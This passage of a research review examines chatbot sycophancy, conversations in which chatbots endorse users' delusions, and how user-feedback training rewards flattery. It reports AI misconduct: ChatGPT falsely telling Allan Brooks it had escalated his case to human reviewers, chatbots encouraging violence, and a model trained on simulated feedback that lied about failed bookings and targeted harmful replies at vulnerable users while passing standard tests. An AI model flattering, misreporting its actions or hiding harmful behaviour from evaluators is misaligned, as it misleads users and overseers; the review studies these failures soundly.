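- spoke frankly, whatever the user wanted to hear

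It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. In the relationship conversations, Claude sometimes agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped users read ordinary friendliness as romantic interest.

About a third of the sycophantic conversations were about relationships. Relationships made up 12% of requests for guidance, and a quarter of those conversations were sycophantic. That is 3% of all requests for guidance, compared with 9% that were sycophantic across all topics. The rate for all other topics combined works out at about 7%. Spirituality had a higher rate than relationships, but far fewer people asked about it.

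The rate was 18% in conversations where the user pushed back and 9% where they didn't. In one case, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer after the user objected. Anthropic suggests that Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it hard for the model to stay neutral when it is under pressure and has only one side of the story. Part of the difference could also come from the classifier, because giving in to a challenge counts as a failure and can happen only in conversations with pushback.

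Pushback explains very little of the 18-point gap in sycophancy between relationship conversations and those on other topics. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% for other topics. Conversations with pushback were nine percentage points more likely to be sycophantic, so six more of them in every hundred would add only about half a point to the rate. Unless pushback has a much stronger effect on Claude in relationship conversations, most of the gap must have another cause. The most likely one seems to be that Claude hears only the user's side of the story.

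The grader was also a Claude model, so it may share blind spots with the Claude models it graded. If Anthropic's training leads Claude to treat a gentle evasion as kindness, the grader will probably do the same. The comparisons between topics are probably more reliable than the 9% figure, since a blind spot that affects every topic equally would largely cancel out.

Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations but in 63.8% of Klem and Peters' tests in the app. The tests count milder behaviour and include only cases where someone deserved criticism, whereas many people who ask for guidance have done nothing wrong and have a reasonable plan. If only one request in five called for criticism, and Claude could be sycophantic only in those, an overall rate of 9% would mean that it was sycophantic in 45% of them. Nobody has published the real proportion, so a low overall rate doesn't show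 that Claude will criticise people when it should. In its own tests, Anthropic found lower rates in later Claude models.

### How sycophancy looks to a reader

Researchers can also ask people whether a chatbot seems sycophantic. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* is a questionnaire with eight statements about how a chatbot behaved in a conversation, which readers rate from 1 to 5. They fall into three groups:

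- **Uncritical agreement:** it supported the user's viewpoint, and didn't disagree or question the user's assumptions.
- **Obsequiousness:** it flattered too much, seemed eager to please and tried to get into the user's good graces.
- **Excitement:** it seemed enthusiastic about the conversation and excited to take part.

The researchers started with 30 statements and cut them down over three studies with 877 people, each of whom read one conversation. In two of the studies, some chatbots were instructed to agree and flatter, and others to challenge the user. Readers gave the flattering chatbots an average score of 4.09 and the challenging ones 2.70. With new readers and new conversations, the scores were 3.94 and 2.92. Three language models then rated 838 conversations, and their scores for the two kinds differed even more. GPT-4's scores, for example, were 4.91 and 2.62.

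These results show that the scale can detect a chatbot told to flatter, but not that it can detect the milder flattery of an ordinary chat. A high score also doesn't mean that the user was wrong, because a chatbot that rightly supports someone will score high on agreement. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) has the same weakness. The paper used Claude Sonnet 4 to rate participants' chats for agreement and flattery on scales from 1 to 9, and counted anything above 5 on the agreement scale as sycophancy. Both ratings pointed to sycophancy on average across the 30 tasks, but some of those participants may have been right.

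The scale is more useful for learning which kinds of sycophancy people mind. Readers trusted obsequious chatbots less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in the two studies) and excited ones more (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust, but the more a chatbot agreed, the more empathetic it seemed (0.34 in both studies). A company that removed the gushing compliments might therefore end most complaints while leaving the undeserved agreement in place. The readers saw someone else's conversation, though, and it may be harder to be objective about a chatbot that agrees with you.

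### Users who dislike it and users who want it

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied what ChatGPT users say on Reddit about the chatbot's sycophancy. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025.

Some users devised tests much like the researchers'. One gave ChatGPT deliberately weak start-up ideas, and it backed every one. Others pretended to be a different person, or gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini to see whether it would be more critical. One user quit a project after deciding that their confidence in it had come from flattery.

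Users also tried to get franker answers. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions and prompts for doing so, such as telling ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning. One user recommended removing any hint of the answer you expect, for example by asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas rather than saying that you felt unwell after eating one and asking whether it is an allergen. That may well produce a more neutral reply, but it leaves out the symptom, which someone with a real allergy most needs to mention.

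Some users valued the validation. People dealing with trauma, isolation or low self-esteem wrote that it had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis, and some said it had saved their lives. A user who claimed to work in mental health praised GPT-4o for telling people that seeking support had taken courage. Another compared ChatGPT to the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who thought therapists should offer clients "unconditional positive regard".

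Much of what these users value isn't sycophancy in the strict sense. Seeking help takes courage, so a chatbot's praise for it is deserved. A chatbot can also accept a person without approving of all their plans. But the same user may get both this kind of support and sycophancy in one evening, and have no easy way to tell them apart.

Noshin and colleagues estimated that 9.96% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophancy and related behaviour, and 9.46% expressed serious concern. These figures come from searching for lists of words, a method that misses sarcasm, so they don't show which side is larger. But they suggest that a noticeable number of people would object if OpenAI removed all of ChatGPT's warmth.

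### Do chatbots echo a user's opinions?

The Ford example raises a broader worry that a chatbot will repeat each user's political views back to them. Moore and colleagues found frequent mirroring in the conversations of 19 users, where 36.3% of the chatbot's messages included a summary of what the user had said. The chatbot often rephrased the user's idea, extended it and told them it had grand implications. But those users were chosen because they had delusional conversations, and none of the studies of ordinary logs described here measured political mirroring.

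The best evidence comes from an experiment. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. The simulated users were identical except for their politics, which they revealed in small talk. They then asked a political question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, four of the systems behaved very differently:

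| System | Response on abortion |
|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | Answered and mirrored every user |
| Grok (xAI) | Agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Answered 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, without taking their side |
| Gemma (Google) | Refused to take a position with anyone |

Five of the six systems kept the same position on climate change and Nazism whatever the user's politics, and Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics. All six agreed with the user's view of pineapple on pizza. So every system can mirror its users, but some do so on a wider range of subjects than others.

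If a chatbot mirrors users' opinions about abortion, two people with opposite views could each conclude that a well-informed outsider agrees with them. Mirroring an opinion isn't a factual error, though, and some users may prefer it to a refusal. The result may overstate what happens in ordinary use, because few people state their politics and then demand an answer three times.

People can reveal their politics without meaning to. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) stored statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters in ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, then asked it eight questions on unrelated subjects. ChatGPT's answers differed according to the politics it had inferred, and it sometimes recommended going to church.

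### What memory and long conversations do

Most tests of sycophancy start with an empty chat, but many users have months of history with ChatGPT. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* tested models with real conversation history. For two weeks, 38 students used a study chatbot for their normal questions, asking 90 each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas based on Reddit posts in which the forum had blamed the poster. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done something wrong.

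| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points |

A memory profile is a short summary of what the model has learned about the user. It had a much larger effect on Gemini, Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini than the full conversations, which added only 12, 2 and 4 points. Llama was the exception, as the full conversations added 25 points. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which the researchers think may matter more than the information in the profile.

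*Recalling Too Well* (2026) also found that memory systems raise sycophancy more than plain chat history does, in tests where a simulated user had expressed a misconception. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from the conversation, perhaps because a summary can keep what the user believed but drop the chatbot's correction. Memories can also give the user undeserved authority. In some *PersistBench* (2026) cases, the memory describes the user as an expert, and the model repeats the user's earlier opinion even though it is clearly wrong.

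It isn't certain that ChatGPT's own memory has these effects. OpenAI doesn't offer the feature through its API, so the researchers who worked with the students built a simple version of it.

Long conversations seem to increase sycophancy in some models even when they contain nothing about the user. When the researchers filled the history with unrelated factual and writing tasks, sycophancy rose by 15 points for Llama, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Arguing with a model probably has a larger effect. Timoneda cites work by Nogueira and colleagues in which arguing over several turns produced two to three times as much sycophancy as asking a direct question.

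The students rated, from 1 to 4, how closely explanations of political subjects such as taxes and immigration matched their own views. Giving a model their history made no significant difference on average. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored a quarter to half a point higher than when it couldn't infer them at all. That is a modest shift, though two weeks is short compared with how long many people have used ChatGPT.

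### How newer ChatGPT models compare with GPT-4o

GPT-4o is known for flattering users, and it was more sycophantic than GPT-5 in long test conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models on the ChatGPT website. Another language model played a user with conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudo-scientific ideas for 20 turns, while research assistants pasted the messages back and forth and graded each reply. GPT-4o showed about three times as much negative behaviour per turn as GPT-5, on a measure that combines sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and reinforcing delusions. The average intensity of sycophancy alone was 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5, according to figures that Klem and Peters quote. GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

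The comparison covers only 14 conversations per model, and the graders agreed with each other only moderately. A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model two months apart, its behaviour completely reversed.

GPT-5 doesn't do better on every test. When Li and colleagues compared how models judged a narrator with how they replied to the user, GPT-5 withheld more of its criticism than GPT-4o and every other model except Llama. The two results are compatible because the graders on the ChatGPT website were looking for overt praise, and a model can praise its users less while still avoiding telling them that they behaved badly.

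The same seems to be true of later versions. A memory profile didn't significantly affect GPT 5.1. But ChatGPT-5.3, the newest version in any of these tests, had the highest rate of the four chatbots in Klem and Peters' tests of the web apps.

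## Conversations in which chatbots endorse false beliefs

In rare cases, a chatbot's agreement helps sustain a false belief that takes over someone's life. The logs of 19 people to whom this happened show chatbots agreeing with users who believed they had made historic discoveries or brought a machine to consciousness. In a large sample of ordinary Claude conversations, about 1 in 1,300 could have severely distorted the user's view of reality. It is much less clear whether chatbots cause such beliefs. The evidence is thin, but it best fits the idea that chatbots strengthen and prolong false beliefs in people who were already vulnerable. A few cases suggest that chatbots can do more than that.

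### What the 19 logs contain

Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from these 19 people. GPT-4o accounts for 81.0% of the messages for which the model is recorded, and GPT-5 for 11.8%. In nine of the logs, the user developed a pseudoscientific theory, such as a way to travel faster than light. Nine logs involved the chatbot's supposed sentience, and four users thought they had supernatural powers.

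Many of the logs began with ordinary requests. One person was writing a screenplay, and another wanted career advice. A third was discussing physics. After the chatbot explained some of it wrongly, this person came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future. They decided to notify space agencies, and the chatbot flattered them for it.

The table gives the main rates, along with how many of the labelling tool's flags most raters upheld when the team checked it.

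| Label | Share of messages | Flags that most raters upheld |
|---|---|---|
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |
| User treats the chatbot as sentient | 20.6% of user messages | 7 of 12 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of chatbot messages | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the chat | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 4 of 13 |

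Each rate is the average of the 19 people's own rates, which matters because the most prolific user supplied 31% of all messages.

The figure for sentience is fairly solid, but the one for grand significance is not. The three raters never all agreed that a message in the test had this feature. If only 4 in 13 flags are right, the true share is closer to 12% than 37.5%, though 13 flags are too few to be confident. The chatbots endorsed delusions in a larger share of messages than users did, but that doesn't show that the chatbots were leading the users. Chatbots usually write much longer messages than people, so each message has more room for a delusional sentence.

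The first version of the paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic, more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another. The lower figure is safer to use because Moore and colleagues give it in their later summary.

### How chatbots answered love, despair and anger

All 19 users expressed friendship or love for the chatbot, and 15 expressed romantic interest at least five times. Moore and colleagues report that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages.

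That number sounds more dramatic than it is, because it must be a ratio of odds rather than of probabilities. About 21.5% of all the chatbot messages in the logs express romantic interest. (The average for each person is only 9.1%, because a few heavy users account for much of the romance.) The paper's method treats messages as independent, so the usual chance of at least one romantic message in three is

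$$1 - (1 - 0.215)^3 = 0.52$$

Multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises the probability from 52% to about 89%. The probability itself can't become 7.4 times as large, because it would exceed 100%. The paper notes that its method probably overstates the usual rate, so the real increase is likely to be larger. But some of the increase must exist because romantic conversations differ from conversations about physics, so it doesn't show that one declaration of love triggers another.

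The chatbot responded inconsistently to the 69 confirmed messages about suicide or self-harm. It usually acknowledged the person's pain, and in 56.4% of cases it discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help. In about a tenth of cases, the tool flagged the chatbot's reply as encouraging or enabling self-harm.

The replies to 82 messages about harming others look worse. Moore and colleagues report that the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. The text of the first version gives 17% for encouragement, probably by mistake, since that matches the rate of discouragement. The 33.3% is also doubtful, because most raters in the check upheld only three of ten flags for encouraging violence, and only two of the 19 users sent five or more violent messages. But at least one reply encouraged a man who wanted revenge on an AI company he blamed for the loss of his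 AI girlfriend.

### Why romantic messages come before longer conversations

Conversations continue more than twice as long after a message that expresses romantic interest as after other messages, and more than 50% longer after one in which the chatbot claims to be sentient. The calculation can't show that these messages cause people to keep talking.

For each label, Moore and colleagues fitted the equation

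$$\log R = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 f + \varepsilon$$

$R$ is the number of messages still to come, $A$ is 1 if the current message has the label and 0 otherwise, and $f$ is the fraction of the conversation already over. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the variation that $A$ and $f$ don't explain. $e^{\beta_1}$ is the ratio of the remaining length with the label to the remaining length without it.

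$f$ depends on the conversation's final length. In a conversation of $N$ messages, $R = N(1-f)$, so a message halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500 messages to come, while one halfway through a 100-message conversation has 50. Comparing messages at the same relative position therefore amounts to comparing the total lengths of their conversations. The finding shows little more than that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations.

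Romance may keep people talking, but a long conversation also has more time to become romantic. Lonely users may also have longer conversations and fall in love more easily. The equation doesn't compare each user only with themselves, so it can't separate these explanations. An experiment could separate them by giving some users a chatbot that kindly declines romance and measuring whether they talk for less time.

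### Allan Brooks and the theory that would save the world

The best-documented case is that of Allan Brooks, a single father of three from Cobourg, Ontario. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) dates its start to 6 May 2025. It began with a question about mathematics, and ChatGPT soon convinced Brooks that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory.

According to OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, Brooks had no history of mental illness and spent 300 hours talking to ChatGPT over 21 days. That is an average of more than 14 hours a day.

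Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, went through the transcript with Brooks's permission. Brooks wrote only about 90,000 of its more than one million words. According to Adler's *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), ChatGPT built up a story in which the fate of the world depended on Brooks. In that story, he had found critical weaknesses in the internet, and signals from his future self proved that he couldn't die. ChatGPT encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency.

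Brooks gave up his false beliefs after about three weeks, with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini, according to Fortune (2025). He felt betrayed and worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder.

Brooks then tried to protect other users by telling ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know what had happened. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally" for OpenAI to review. When he questioned this, ChatGPT insisted that his distress had automatically set off an internal alert and that it had also raised one manually. A few hours later he asked for an update, and ChatGPT answered that a human would review the conversation as a "high-severity incident".

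None of this had any basis. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't send a conversation to human reviewers and can't see whether automatic systems have flagged one. By this point Brooks no longer believed in his theory, so ChatGPT wasn't endorsing a delusion, but as before, it told a distressed man what he hoped to hear and became more specific when he questioned it. Another distressed user, who died in April 2025, had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

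Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. When he objected, he got a general message about chatbots making mistakes, and his third attempt went no better. OpenAI could have noticed the problem without his reports, because its own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages when Adler ran them on the transcript.

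Psychiatrists' standard diagnostic manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change despite conflicting evidence. Brooks gave up his belief after a second opinion, so it may not have been a delusion by this definition. That makes his case weaker evidence that chatbots cause psychosis, but arguably more worrying, because it suggests that people can lose three weeks to a false belief without being ill.

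### How rare such conversations are

People like Brooks are too unusual to show what happens in ordinary use. The Washington Post's shared chats are closer to ordinary use. In one reply, quoted by Gizmodo, ChatGPT treated *Monsters, Inc.* as evidence of a plot. Some of the Post's users also discussed their own ideas for breakthrough medical treatments, and some of the 19 spirals began in a similar way. But a reply to a strange question doesn't show that the user believed it, and nobody knows how typical these chats are.

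Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* provides a denominator. The study covers about 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. One of the things it measures is reality distortion potential, meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form distorted beliefs about reality. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation that passed an initial screening:

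- **Mild:** the chatbot is sycophantic or lets a small factual error pass.
- **Moderate:** it supports questionable beliefs, doesn't challenge misperceptions or gives biased information.
- **Severe:** it confirms delusional beliefs or provides invented information.

| | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | about 0.40% | 250 |
| Severe | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that the user adopted a false belief | 0.048% | 2,100 |

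The moderate rate of about 0.40% is an estimate. *Who's in Charge?* analyses 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe, which make up 0.48% of the sample if no others received those ratings. Subtracting the severe ones gives the moderate rate. Anthropic also puts the severe rate at roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations.

Few of these conversations resembled Brooks's. The distortions were most often about what other people think or feel, as when Claude confirms that someone's ex is clearly a narcissist. Claude rarely invented facts outright. More often, it strongly supported a belief the user already had or spoke with false confidence about something nobody could know.

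Some of the most severe conversations, though, closely resembled the 19 logs. Claude told users that they were prophets, or that ordinary events such as technical glitches proved that people were stalking them. Users then built on each confirmation, and most conversations with moderate or severe distortion escalated. Some people ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most of those who adopted a false belief showed no regret and still believed it when the conversation ended.

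The true rates could be higher or lower. The initial screening missed about a tenth of the conversations with any moderate or severe problem. The researchers report that over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a rating that is off by one level could still count a moderate conversation as severe. Because these cases are so rare, a few such errors could change the total a lot. The figure for adopted beliefs is probably too low, because people can believe something without saying so in the chat.

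The severe rate of 0.076% is also per conversation, so the study doesn't show how many people are affected. If every conversation carried the same risk, someone who has 500 a year would have about a 32% chance of at least one severe one ($1 - 0.99924^{500}$). But a programmer's chats about code carry almost no risk, while a few people probably have severe conversations repeatedly. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure is close to the severe rate, but it counts people and describes their condition, not the chatbot's replies.

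ChatGPT's rate might be quite different, since both the model and the users differ. The paper gives the example of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which would have 76,000 severe ones even at a rate of 0.076%.

### Do chatbots cause delusions?

A chatbot might cause a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. It might amplify a vulnerability that would otherwise have led to something milder. Or its logs might record an illness that would have appeared anyway. The right explanation may differ from person to person.

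Some people who share delusions with a chatbot would have become delusional without it. People have worked new technology into their delusions for more than a century. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and later patients thought that radio and television were sending them secret messages. If 1 adult in 5,000 has a first psychotic episode each year and ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users, about 240,000 of them would have one each year even if chatbots had no effect. Many would type their delusions into ChatGPT, and someone in a manic episode may well type all night.

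Clinical reports can't establish what would have happened without the chatbot. Moore and colleagues cite a published case of new psychosis in a single patient who used a chatbot, and a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them, but those 38 were already receiving psychiatric care. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports that Morrin and colleagues examined 17 cases from news articles. In some, the person moved from harmless practical use to a consuming fixation. That fits the idea that the chatbot contributed, but journalists are more likely to write about someone whose life was normal before. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) has a similar selection problem, because all nine interviewees in the study already considered themselves victims of such a spiral.

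The psychiatrist Keith Sakata favours the view that chatbots amplify delusions. In Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they're probably making it worse*, he compares the process to *folie à deux*, in which two people with early delusions reinforce each other. Unlike a television, a chatbot replies at any hour and can add new details to the delusion.

The 19 logs give this view some support. In 15 of them, Moore and colleagues' tool flagged at least five messages in which the user reported having a mental disorder or thinking they had one. But the label includes common conditions such as ADHD and past depression, and raters upheld only six of ten flags in the check. There is also no comparison group to show whether 15 of 19 is unusual among people who write thousands of personal messages.

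### Who influences whom

If logs only recorded an illness, a chatbot's messages shouldn't help to predict what the user writes next. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested this on what appears to be the same set of 19 people. They modelled the chance $p$ that a user's next message endorses a delusion:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2$$

Here $z_1$ adds up the chatbot's earlier delusional messages and $z_2$ adds up the user's own, with older messages counting for less. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages. Together, the two equations describe four kinds of influence, each with its own strength and half-life, the number of turns it takes for a message's influence to fall by half.

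| Influence of earlier messages | Initial strength | Half-life, in turns | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users had a strong effect on the chatbot that faded almost immediately, while the chatbot's effect on users was weaker but lasted longer. The researchers' model fitted the logs much worse when they removed the chatbot's influence on the user from it.

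The chatbot's own earlier messages did the most to keep a delusion going. A likely reason is that a language model's reply continues the text so far, so once that text describes a theory as historic, the most likely next reply does too. This could also explain why Brooks got a more sensible answer from Gemini, whose conversation presumably didn't include three weeks of ChatGPT's praise.

None of this proves that chatbots changed anyone's mind. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows only that one thing helps to predict another. A man may write something delusional, receive a delusional reply and then write something more extreme because his mania is getting worse, not because of the reply. Their model includes the user's earlier messages, but those are a poor guide to how ill he is.

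Labeling errors might also create some of the pattern. The classifier saw the preceding messages, so it may have labeled an ambiguous "yes, exactly" from the user as delusional only because the chatbot had just written something delusional. Such errors would exaggerate how much the user and the chatbot influence each other.

### What simulations and experiments add

Researchers can simulate a delusional user to test how a chatbot responds without putting anyone at risk. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a study in which researchers at City University of New York and King's College London invented a user with symptoms of psychosis. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model tried to calm the user, so chatbots don't inevitably endorse delusions. Studies with invented users can't show how the replies affect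 a real person. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which measures chatbot behaviours linked to delusions, has the same limit.

Other simulations model the user's beliefs. Moore and colleagues cite one by Chandra and colleagues, *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. An ideal Bayesian adjusts their beliefs to new evidence exactly as probability theory requires.

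A simpler example shows how a healthy person could go wrong. Someone thinks there is a 1% chance that their theory is right. They assume that a chatbot is twice as likely to praise a correct theory as a false one, and they treat each reply as independent evidence. Each compliment then doubles the odds from their starting point of 1 to 99, so the person's confidence reaches 24% after five compliments and 91% after ten. If the chatbot praises every theory, the compliments are not evidence at all, and the person's confidence should still be 1%. Their only mistake is the common one of trusting a bad source.

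MIT News summarises an experiment in which people's belief in conspiracy theories fell by 20% after they talked with GPT-4 Turbo. The effect was still there two months later. This is direct evidence that chatbots can change beliefs, though in this case the conversations weakened false beliefs. It doesn't show that a chatbot can create a clinical delusion, which is much more than a mistaken opinion.

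Amplification seems the most likely explanation for most of the serious cases. Strange beliefs are fairly common among healthy people, and they become a clinical problem mainly when someone is preoccupied with them, convinced of them and distressed by them. A chatbot that praises an idea for 14 hours a day could plausibly increase all three. For people like Brooks, with no known history of illness, the chatbot may well have caused the false belief. In some cases the chatbot probably only recorded an existing illness, but that explanation fits badly with logs in which the chatbot supplied the idea.

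### What evidence would settle it

The three explanations make different predictions:

| Evidence | Chatbots cause delusions | Chatbots amplify them | Chatbots only record them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First psychotic episodes as chatbots spread | Become more common | Become more severe, and perhaps more common | Stay the same |
| Timing of first symptoms | After heavy use begins | Before it, then worse with use | Before it, with no effect of use |
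| Effect of a more sceptical chatbot | Protects healthy people too | Helps mainly vulnerable people | Changes the chats but not the illness |

Researchers could use national health records to answer the first question, although drug use and access to care also change over time. To answer the second, they would need to link donated logs, which usually include dates, to medical records. They would also need logs from people who had equally long and personal conversations and stayed well.

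An experiment would provide the most convincing evidence. Mehta and colleagues say that it would be unethical to manipulate a chatbot's behaviour to see whether people become deluded, which is clearly right if the manipulation makes the chatbot worse. But a company could give a random half of its users a better version, one that questions grand claims and suggests a second opinion, while the rest kept the current one.

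Such a trial would have to be very large. If 1 person in 5,000 has a first psychotic episode each year, a group of a million users would have about 200 cases a year. The difference between two groups of that size would typically vary by around 20 cases by chance, so the trial could detect a drop of a third but not one of 5%. Only a company with hundreds of millions of users could easily run it. The company would also need medical records, because a user who stops writing about a delusion may still believe it.

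## How feedback and commercial incentives shape chatbot behaviour

Chatbots flatter people partly because users tend to give higher ratings to a chatbot that takes their side. Those ratings, along with users' habits, affect how companies train their models and which versions they release. Critics add that companies have little reason to discourage flattery, because flattered users come back. Companies have made real changes since 2025 but have published few measurements of whether those changes help.

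### How a rating becomes a reply

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. When it uses ratings in training, the process goes roughly like this:

1. Users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on ChatGPT's replies.
2. OpenAI turns the ratings into a reward signal and combines it with others, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. Each signal has a weight.
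3. In training, the combined signals score the model's replies, and high-scoring replies become more likely.
4. OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and usage with those for the old one.

Users' approval can therefore count twice, once in training and again when OpenAI decides what to release. People using the new version then provide the next round of ratings. If users who dislike flattery have left by then, those ratings will favour flattery even more, though nobody seems to have measured this.

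The weights matter a great deal. Suppose that a reply's total reward is

$$R = A + wU$$

where $A$ is a grader's score for accuracy, $U$ is the user's approval and $w$ is the weight on approval. The man who wants to bring up his sister's debt in his wedding toast might get either of these replies:

| Reply | Accuracy | Approval | Reward if $w$ = 0.5 | Reward if $w$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That would probably spoil the wedding. Talk to her alone." | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.40 |
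| "That's a brave way to set a boundary." | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.50 |

The honest reply ranks above the flattering one until $w$ reaches 0.75, and beyond that the order reverses, although the replies themselves are unchanged.

A program can check his arithmetic, giving "she owes you €180" a 1 for accuracy and "she owes you €200" a 0. With the same approval scores as before, the wrong sum scores higher overall only if $w$ is above 2.5. As the weight on approval rises, flattery should therefore appear first in personal advice, where a grader can't be sure which reply is right.

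### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a noticeably more sycophantic version of GPT-4o. OpenAI said the model flattered users and also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Weakening that signal is like raising $w$ in the example above.

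OpenAI's checks before release missed the model's sycophancy, which no test measured. The model did well on the standard tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI had researchers working on mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The company put the users' approval ahead of the testers' doubts, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

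By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The company also said it would add tests for sycophancy and block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when users' ratings look good.

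OpenAI's account is believable, partly because it is embarrassing for the company. But OpenAI called it an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison of the same model trained with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings probably contributed, but how much is unclear.

Restoring the old version didn't solve the problem either. Allan Brooks's conversation about his world-saving theory began on 6 May, a week after the rollback. It seems the GPT-4o that OpenAI described as more balanced was still sycophantic enough to keep him pursuing the theory for three weeks.

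### A model trained to please simulated users

Five months before the update, the laboratory study *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that such training could have much stronger effects. Other language models played the users and rated the replies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. In each round, the researchers trained the model to write more like its best-rated replies and less like its worst-rated ones.

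After safety training, the model behaved well at first in almost every setting. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging simulated users who wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone. It also learned to report failed ticket bookings as successful, because the user couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.

The most worrying result came from an experiment in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to use background information about each user to tell the two groups apart. It gave harmful replies to the 2% and responded appropriately to everyone else.

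Ordinary tests would easily miss this. In 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, only about 20 would involve a user from the vulnerable group. After training, the model scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. For the same reason, a low average rate of sycophancy in ChatGPT wouldn't show that its most dependent users are safe.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training data made little difference, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better. The booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings, but it began talking users out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York.

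These results show what the incentive can produce, but not how often it does so in real products. Williams and colleagues designed simulated users who reward harm and trained the model on user approval until it stopped improving, whereas OpenAI uses approval as one signal among several. How much the experiment matters in practice therefore depends on whether real people also reward bad replies.

### Do people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them?

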